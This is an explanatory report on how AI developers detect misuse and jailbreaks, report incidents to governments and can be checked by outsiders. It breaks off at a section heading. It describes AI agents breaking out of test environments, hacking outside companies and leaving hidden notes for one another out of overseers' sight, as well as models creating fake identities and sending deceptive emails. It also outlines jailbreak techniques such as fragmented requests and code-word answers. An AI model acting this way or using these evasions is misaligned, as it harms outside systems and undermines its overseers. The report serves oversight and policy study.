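# How AI developers monitor misuse, report serious incidents to governments, and can be checked on both

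## What developers have promised

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made public promises about what they will do when a person uses a model to cause harm, or when a model does something dangerous on its own. They made most of these promises voluntarily. To keep them, developers have to watch their models' inputs, outputs and accounts for signs of these problems (monitoring) and report serious incidents to a government body (notification). Someone outside the company also has to gather evidence on whether it does what it promised (verification).

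A company cannot report an event it never noticed, and outsiders can hardly check how a company handled an event they have never heard of. Nearly all the evidence sits on the developer's own computers. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes what OpenAI's researchers told a security conference that August. They had traced the breach back to early May, when agents that were struggling with their assigned tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, where nobody outside OpenAI could read them.

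### The events in question

Misuse is when a person breaks the developer's rules by using a model to cause or prepare harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, notes that OpenAI regularly reports on accounts it has banned for phishing, writing malware and running covert influence campaigns, including an Iranian one.

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, might ask for them one harmless-looking step at a time. Misuse and jailbreaks often occur together, but either can happen without the other. A fraudster can have a model write a friendly letter to a pensioner without bypassing any safeguard, and a security researcher may jailbreak a model only to report the flaw to the developer.

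A breakout, in which an AI agent leaves its test environment and acts on outside systems without permission, can happen without a malicious user. During a cybersecurity test of Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1, a contractor called Irregular misconfigured the environment and left the model with internet access. The model then found a weakness in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorized changes. According to Nolan, Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape" because the fault lay in the configuration, though the distinction probably mattered little to the affected company.

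A company that promises to report "incidents" still has to decide how to count them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and it said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors and were not 19 separate incidents.

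Broadly, a serious incident is an event grave enough that a commitment or a law calls for telling a government, such as a user obtaining real help towards a biological weapon. Tricking a chatbot into swearing would not qualify. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, the filter that screens for questions about weapons might stop working for a weekend when nobody asks such a question. The weakness is the same as it would have been in a disaster, and probably only the developer knows about it.

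### The White House commitments of 2023

The earliest joint promises date from July 2023, when the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a common list. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has eight items, some of which have little to do with misuse, such as watermarks for AI-generated images. Items about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the best model the company was producing at the time.

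One item comes close to incident reporting. The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information, among themselves and with governments, on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and "attempts to circumvent safeguards" (jailbreaks). The text under that heading is weaker. It commits each company to set up or join a forum that develops shared standards and "can facilitate" the sharing of information about threats, within the limits of privacy law and contracts. A company could therefore keep the promise as written by joining a forum, even if it never mentioned a jailbreak there.

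The signatories promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws, but they did not promise to look for jailbreaks among their customers. They also promised a program to detect insider threats, but its purpose is to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They agreed to use independent experts in the red-teaming and to publish a report on each significant new model, with its safety evaluations and limitations. Under these commitments, outsiders help test models, but nobody has the job of checking whether a company keeps the eight promises.

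Companies went on to share information with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information on exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to or manipulation of frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute reviewed the agreement and found it unclear how it was being implemented and used. The institute also saw no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with the rest of the industry.

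### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. The sixteen signatories included most of the large American developers, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese company Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and describe how the company will stay below them and what it will do if it cannot. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

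In the Seoul text, monitoring means tracking how close a model is to a threshold. Misuse appears as something to foresee in a risk assessment, but the signatories did not promise to watch for it as it happens.

Governments have a somewhat larger role than in 2023. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share details they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The clause singles out only the government of the country where a company has its headquarters, although a model can do harm anywhere. The companies are to share an account of their risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards, but the clause would not oblige them to alert a government if a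 model escaped their control.

Each company must explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework. A company could meet this requirement by stating that none of them take part. The signatories may also change their approach over time, as long as they explain the change publicly.

### The promises of 2026

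The next arrangement with the US government covered models before their release. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary review of frontier models, and in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting. According to Nolan's sources, developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before launch. The review reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, though one person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither criterion had been clearly defined. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published the text as concern about threats grew. From what reporters have learned, the framework concerns models' capabilities before release, but outsiders cannot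 tell whether it also covers incidents.

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump has adopted for AI. By then Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed breakouts, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, linked the Accord's wording on hacking to those disclosures. The Accord runs to two pages, one of them signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows it almost clause by clause. Each company is to have four layers of controls and audits:

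1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
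3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord does not require companies to notify a government, although the president signed it. In both accounts of its terms, the reports go to the committee of the board, and no clause names a public agency as a recipient. The Accord would require a company whose model broke into a hospital's network to fix the fault and inform its own directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, but only with each other.

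The Accord goes further on checking than the promises of 2023 and 2024, because an outside auditor examines the company's own controls as well as its models. The value of this audit depends on matters the Accord does not settle, such as how much the auditor may see. The reported terms also do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings, although the signatories say that the four layers will give the public confidence. The wording on monitoring concerns the behavior of models. It covers misuse by customers only if a company chooses to read the references to biosecurity and chemical threats as including it.

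Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. The text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

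Six weeks later, on November 9, a group of governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris that does mention incident reporting. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes policymakers, researchers and developers as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the next paragraph, the signatories more cautiously "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on "material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase is the closest any of the joint promises comes to covering near misses. The signatories also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. These passages do not specify what a company should report, to whom or by when.

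Developers made firmer promises in Paris on other points. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to set up mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The lists of signatories differ slightly. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government names nine of each, including Britain and Japan but not the Japanese company Sakana AI.

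The companies have therefore not all promised the same things:

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | no | yes |
| xAI | no | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia | yes | no | yes | no |
| Mistral AI | no | yes | no | yes |

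### What companies wrote for themselves

Some developers have added their own clauses on notifying governments. The Future of Life Institute collected them in late 2025, and they are quoted here as they stood then. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised "We will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" for any model that needed more protection than the company's AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard, a set of protections for models below the policy's more dangerous capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered models that had reached a critical capability level, meaning a threshold of dangerous ability, and posed "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". For such models, the company wrote, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so would help make frontier AI safer. The institute found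 no comparable clause at OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

Both clauses concern capabilities. Anthropic's applies once a model is capable enough to need stronger protection, even if nobody has misused it and the company has not yet released it. If Anthropic had already notified the government about a model, and a customer then jailbroke it and got help with a pathogen, the clause would give Anthropic no new reason to notify the government, because the model would need the same protections as before. Google's clause could in principle cover such a case if the jailbreak showed that the risk was unmitigated, but only once the company had judged the risk material to public safety as a whole. Even if a government received every report due under these clauses, it would learn a good deal about which models are dangerous but might learn nothing about what people had done with them.

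Anthropic's "We will notify" is also a firmer commitment than Google's "We aim to share." If a model crosses the threshold and no agency is told, Anthropic has broken its word. Google could share nothing and still say that it had the aim, that sharing would not have made frontier AI safer, or that the risk was not material. An outsider would have to dispute Google's judgment on each point, mostly without seeing the basis for it. Anthropic's commitment still names no agency and sets no deadline, and either company can rewrite its own policy.

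The gap was larger for incident reporting. In the same late-2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute looked for a published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and recorded "No information found" for all five. Companies may still have internal plans, but outsiders cannot hold them to plans they have not published. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, with thresholds for escalation and staff on call, and that it had used its ability to withdraw a model worldwide when an update to GPT-4o turned out to be overly flattering. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, reported a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular kinds of risk.

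This has changed since then, mainly because of legislation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. This is the law's term for the events they must report to the state. Progress on a shared voluntary standard looks slower, given that the companies in Paris were still exploring whether a mechanism would help.

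Laws now cover part of what the promises left out. Under SB 53, reports go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces those rules. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how signatories can comply and sets deadlines measured in days. Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI services to report unlawful content and misuse by users to the authorities, though more to control information than to prevent catastrophe. In the United States, some developers support a national version. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*,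 as "reverse federalism", in which federal law would take over recent and pending state laws. The companies intended their 2023 commitments to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but OpenAI's proposal still cites them to argue that many building blocks of a federal framework already exist.

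## How a developer watches for misuse and jailbreaks

A popular model has too many conversations for people to read them all, so developers leave nearly all of the monitoring for misuse and jailbreaks to software. The main tool is the classifier, a program (often a smaller AI model) that scores how likely text is to belong to a forbidden category. Above a certain score, the developer can have the system block the answer, log the conversation, slow the user down or pass the case to a more expensive check.

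### Before and during the answer

Suppose a user tells an AI agent that a company is retiring its billing system, and asks it to check that the server is reachable and list what is on it. The user then asks the agent to overwrite the ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover the contents. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a synthetic conversation like this, generated at the AI developer Reflection AI. A monitor has to distinguish sabotage from routine maintenance, and the first message offers very little evidence to tell them apart.

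A developer can screen messages before the model answers. An input classifier scores the user's message, and if the score is too high, the system refuses. This check makes every user wait slightly longer, and the developer pays for an extra computation per message. Anthropic's early design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), paired an input classifier with an output classifier, which scored the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway. The input classifier was also meant to catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

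When a classifier flags a request, a developer can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier for cyber misuse. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic designed it to block single requests for help with planning an attack, developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or evading defenses. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* (2026) notes that Fable 5 falls back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for "high risk" queries. A harmless user who trips the filter therefore still gets an answer. Users may object if they aren't told about the switch. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over a Fable 5 safeguard that silently downgraded some answers. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard deep in a 319-page safety document, and it responded to the backlash by being more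 open about it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic's testers got around separate checks on input and output. Attackers can scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless document and have the model reassemble them. They can also have the model answer in code words, for example by calling a chemical a food flavoring, so that the answer looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the question.

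Tricks like these tend to make the model perform worse. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The researchers were worried by this difference because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores each new portion of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They paid testers to seek detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted a serious vulnerability whenever one attack worked on more than five of the questions. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but it rests on only two cases. The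 exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

Users expect to see text appear immediately, so checks on the output have to keep up with the model. A developer can hold back each word until it has been scored, or show it immediately and risk showing something harmful before blocking it. OpenAI described a compromise in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests). In higher-risk uses, a quick check runs as the model writes and pauses the text only when something looks wrong. A slower check then either blocks the answer or lets it resume. Delay matters more when the model is an agent with access to real systems. If an agent deletes a billing ledger, an alert an hour later can help explain what happened but comes too late to prevent the deletion.

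### Signals from inside the model

Running a second language model over every exchange is expensive. A cheaper method uses the numbers that the first model has already computed. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that scores these activations instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

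p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the computation required for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They took 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

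One odd token can produce a high score in harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training and used a running average afterwards. Alfano and colleagues instead gave their probe a small memory that it updates with every token, so its score for a request also depends on what came before. In the billing conversation, the probe raised no alert at the request for a list, but it did at the order to overwrite the ledger and again at the agent's reasoning and command. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model the researchers used as a text monitor for comparison, missed both. The researchers chose that example, but the probe also did better over their whole test set, catching 93.1% of harmful passages against 72.7% for Kimi K3.

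Even a probe that takes little compute causes some delay. Alfano and colleagues measured this delay with 64 simultaneous users, each of whom received a token only after the probe had scored it. When the probe shared a chip with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but the system then needed five chips instead of four.

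### Training a classifier and setting its threshold

A classifier learns from examples labeled harmful or harmless. Few people ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, so developers generate most of the harmful examples themselves. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a set of rules on which kinds of content to allow and forbid, and used it to generate training examples. It added altered versions of these examples and a large pool of harmless text. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples.

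Alfano and colleagues used an AI attacker to try to get other models to carry out harmful cyber tasks. They combined the resulting conversations with others from real use and outside suppliers, giving 52,387 training conversations in total. An AI judge divided each conversation into passages and labeled each passage by answering a fixed series of policy questions. Labeling passages takes more work than labeling whole conversations, but it separates harmful requests from the refusals that often follow, which a monitor should not block.

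The researchers excluded passages from both training and testing when the judge's answers did not determine a label. The 93.1% catch rate therefore covers only cases the judge could label. The rate would probably be lower on doubtful cases, which are common in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques.

Cunningham and colleagues had labels only for whole exchanges, which creates a problem when a harmful answer has a harmless beginning. A probe trained to call every token of that answer harmful would learn to distrust ordinary openings. They solved this by giving each token t a weight in training that depends on its current smoothed score z:

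weight of t = exp(z_t / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens in the exchange

The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening has low scores and so gets little weight. In a harmless exchange, a token with a high score gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty, which suits a system in which one false alarm can cut off an entire answer.

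After training, the developer has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system acts. A lower threshold raises the catch rate, or recall, which is the share of real misuse that the monitor flags. It also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Developers usually fix an acceptable false-positive rate first. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and then measured how many attacks got through.

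The share of harmless conversations that a probe flags depends heavily on which conversations the developer uses. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations. The probe then flagged 5.44% of a fresh set of the same kind, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. They also tested it on single requests, which differed in form from most of its training data. At the same threshold, it flagged 5.73% of harmless cybersecurity questions and caught 78.7% of harmful ones. General-purpose language models outperformed the probe on these short requests when the researchers allowed few false positives.

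### Cheap checks first, expensive checks second

Developers can make a careful classifier practical by running it on only a small part of their traffic. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Frequent false alarms from the probe are tolerable because they lead to a second check rather than directly to a refusal. Combining the scores also works well because a probe and a text classifier tend to make different mistakes.

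The researchers ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, without letting it affect users. They compared it with three earlier designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attack attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
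| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's original system, from early 2025, refused 0.38% of real queries and added 23% to computing costs, so the company made considerable progress within a year. The last row of the table is based on a single serious vulnerability, which a tester found after 30 hours. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight weapons questions. Paid testers had not found one against the previous design either, but experts outside the bounty program later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

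OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to determine whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the system passes the content to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to place it in a taxonomy of threats and block whatever is high-risk. The classifier would probably pass on a student's question about how viruses enter cells, and the reasoner would probably clear it. On difficult test cases, some from real traffic, OpenAI found that the whole system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. OpenAI gave no false-positive rate alongside these figures, so outsiders cannot work out how many innocent users the system stops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two-stage design for the company's September model.

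Outside testing has produced less favorable results. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a mixture of dangerous and harmless biology prompts. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. In the same test, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the prompts that SecureBio thought it should refuse, but it answered fewer of the harmless ones (95.3%, down from 99%). SecureBio's results suggest that a catch rate measured by a developer on its own test cases is a poor guide to how a model would do on someone else's. They do not refute OpenAI's 94.8%, because each organization drew its own line between dangerous and harmless, and some of the answers that got through may have been of little use to an attacker.

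The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as developing exploits. Unlike a real attacker, the testers could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

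Alfano and colleagues got a better result by replaying attacks that had already worked against their company's model, Beam. With the probe running, the share of attack attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had never faced the probe, so could not adapt to it. Even so, at least one successful attack went unnoticed for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks tested.

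Anthropic decided in November 2026 that its misuse filters were not yet good enough, and Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until they improved. Holding back a product is expensive, so the decision is probably a better sign of how much the company's leaders trust the filters than any single test score.

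### Why most flagged conversations are harmless

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, 100 of which are misuse. If the first stage of its monitor catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will flag 95 real cases and about 100,000 harmless ones each day.

The second stage keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones, which leaves about 86 real cases and 1,000 harmless ones. The precision, meaning the share of flagged cases that really are misuse, is 86 ÷ 1,086, or about 8%, so most of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. The system has also missed 14 real cases.

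Precision is low mainly because misuse is rare. If 10,000 of the daily conversations were misuse, the same two stages would leave about 8,550 real cases and still only 1,000 harmless ones, a precision of about 90%. In the original example, catching every real case would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the second stage's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 46%.

The assumption that the second stage clears 99% of the harmless cases may be too optimistic. The 100,000 harmless conversations that reach it are those the first stage flagged, perhaps because they came from toxicologists, security testers or crime novelists. A second classifier trained on similar examples might well flag them too. This is a good reason to combine classifiers that make different mistakes, as Anthropic's researchers did.

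Developers also need much stronger evidence to investigate someone than to withhold an answer, because a false alarm matters more in an investigation. If the imaginary service refused 0.05% of queries, as Anthropic's system did, and each conversation were one query, it would refuse 50,000 a day, and at most one refusal in 500 would be justified. Most of the people affected would be mildly annoyed and could rephrase the question, but the 50,000 would be useless as a list of suspects.

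### After the conversation ends

Some of that evidence comes from slower checks on past conversations. These checks can use larger models and review a whole conversation, or a month of conversations. They happen too late to block an answer, but the developer can still limit what the user does next.

Repeated blocked requests are one of the more useful signs of misuse. A single refused question about a toxin is weak evidence of bad intent, but twenty rewordings in one evening suggest that the user is trying to get past the filter. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), an early list of good practices, recommended that when several of a user's requests are blocked in short succession, developers respond with measures such as warnings, limits on how fast the user can send requests, and stricter filters. It also warned against penalizing safety researchers, or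 people looking for help with a subject such as self-harm.

OpenAI sets risk thresholds for accounts. When an account reaches one, it may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. Short of suspending or banning the user, the company can monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, or ask the user to apply to a program for vetted professionals. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to have a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. Those accounts lose most help with dual-use cyber work, meaning work that could serve either attack or defense. This restricts a small group of users instead of all of them, but it seriously hinders any security researcher whom the company has misjudged.

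OpenAI relies on this slower layer. It wrote that it worried less about a single answer getting past one defense because a person trying to build a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help, which frequent refusals and bans would hinder. This argument is plausible for a novice, who has many things to learn, but weaker for an expert who is missing only one step.

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A network administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they begin to look like preparation for a break-in.

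The person might also use a different account for each question. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. A developer can connect accounts by looking for signs such as shared payment details or nearly identical prompts. This is harder when the account belongs to a business with thousands of its own customers. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an optional identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

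In December 2024, Anthropic described another way to look for patterns, a tool called Clio. It uses a language model to summarize conversations without private details, then groups similar summaries and labels each group, so analysts do not need to read the conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules. Clio is better suited to finding bulk activity than a lone attacker, because it protects privacy partly by leaving out groups that are too small.

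### What continuous monitoring requires

Developers have to monitor every way of reaching a model, since an attacker needs only one unmonitored route. OpenAI's topic classifiers and safety reasoner cover all conversations with the GPT-5.6 models, but its activation classifiers do not run on Luna, the least capable of the three. Astra has a separate monitor for actions that the user did not intend, but it does not run on Chat Completions, one of the company's interfaces for programmers. On another interface, some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check them but cannot link them to each other or automatically pause the conversation.

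Someone also has to review the alerts. At ten minutes each, the 1,086 flagged conversations in the invented example would take 181 hours a day to review. That would require about 23 people working eight-hour shifts every day, including weekends, not counting the time to investigate real cases fully. Many of them would need to know enough biology or computer security to distinguish an attack from ordinary work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it has a rapid-response program that runs around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks.

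After someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer has to reproduce it, block it and its close variants, and test later models against it. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the best jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one. With blocking on, the model initially solved 10.0% under that jailbreak, and none after further fixes. OpenAI later retested old jailbreaks on Astra and found that none had become materially more effective.

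Monitors can also get worse without anyone attacking them, because users change what they do or the developer changes the model. Engineers call this drift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on detecting cyber misuse, reports that probes trained on short texts failed to generalize to long ones. Alfano and colleagues found that every monitor they tested got worse at detection as conversations grew longer, although the longer conversations also differed in content. Conversations from real use were harder to classify than artificial ones. Activations differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each model.

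A developer has to keep measuring to notice drift. False positives are fairly easy to estimate, because staff can check how many of a sample of blocked conversations were harmless. Missed misuse is much harder to estimate. In the invented example, the 14 missed cases are among nearly 100 million other conversations, and a random sample of 100,000 would most likely contain none of them. The developer can instead plant test cases, much as the US Government Accountability Office sends undercover investigators to test federal programs. This measures how well the monitor catches the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

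### What the developer cannot see

These methods work only if conversations pass through the developer's computers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model privately. The developer then has no conversations to check and no accounts to restrict. The UK government noted in 2023 that many of the methods it listed for preventing misuse were unavailable for such models, although developers could still try to enforce their licenses.

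Some business customers use OpenAI's own service under a Zero Data Retention arrangement, which means the company does not keep prompts or answers once it has processed a request. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires OpenAI to report if they appear to be genuine. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing safety checks for these customers looked at each interaction separately. They could have blocked the order to wipe the billing ledger, but they could not have connected Houze's questions about the software flaw and remote access.

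Anthropic responded by ending the arrangement for its most capable models. Businesses that want to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must let the company keep their data for 30 days. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it essential against attacks "that span multiple requests". Some customers did stay away, including the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its questions. Thirty days may also be too short for a thorough investigation. The UK government thought severe cases might require logs from several months earlier.

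OpenAI is trying to keep its promise in another way, called Private Safety Processing. The customer's conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff cannot read the conversation, even after an alert, unless the customer decides to share it. This is a serious handicap if most alerts are false, as in the invented example, because the company would have to act on a signal it could not check or ask for evidence from a customer who might be the culprit. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

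Cloud companies that resell access to a model create a similar gap. The reseller may know who the customer is and hold the records, while the developer sees little or none of the traffic. Detecting a pattern of misuse then depends on the reseller's own monitoring and on what its contract lets it pass on.

A harmful project is hard to detect when someone splits it into harmless-looking parts, even if the developer keeps all its records. Better links between conversations and accounts help, but only within one company. If the person takes each part to a different developer, each developer sees only a few ordinary questions. To recognize the project, the companies would have to compare what they had seen, and they would first need a reason to share those questions.

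## What happens after a user is flagged

When a monitor flags a conversation, the developer knows only that some text resembles misuse. It still has to find out what the user was trying to do, whether the same person has other accounts, and whether anyone is in danger. Most flags are never investigated this closely. For the few that are, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators review the activity, identify the people behind it where the evidence allows, ban their accounts, and use the findings to improve the company's defenses. Some leads come from intelligence partners or public sources instead of the company's own monitoring.

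### How an investigation runs

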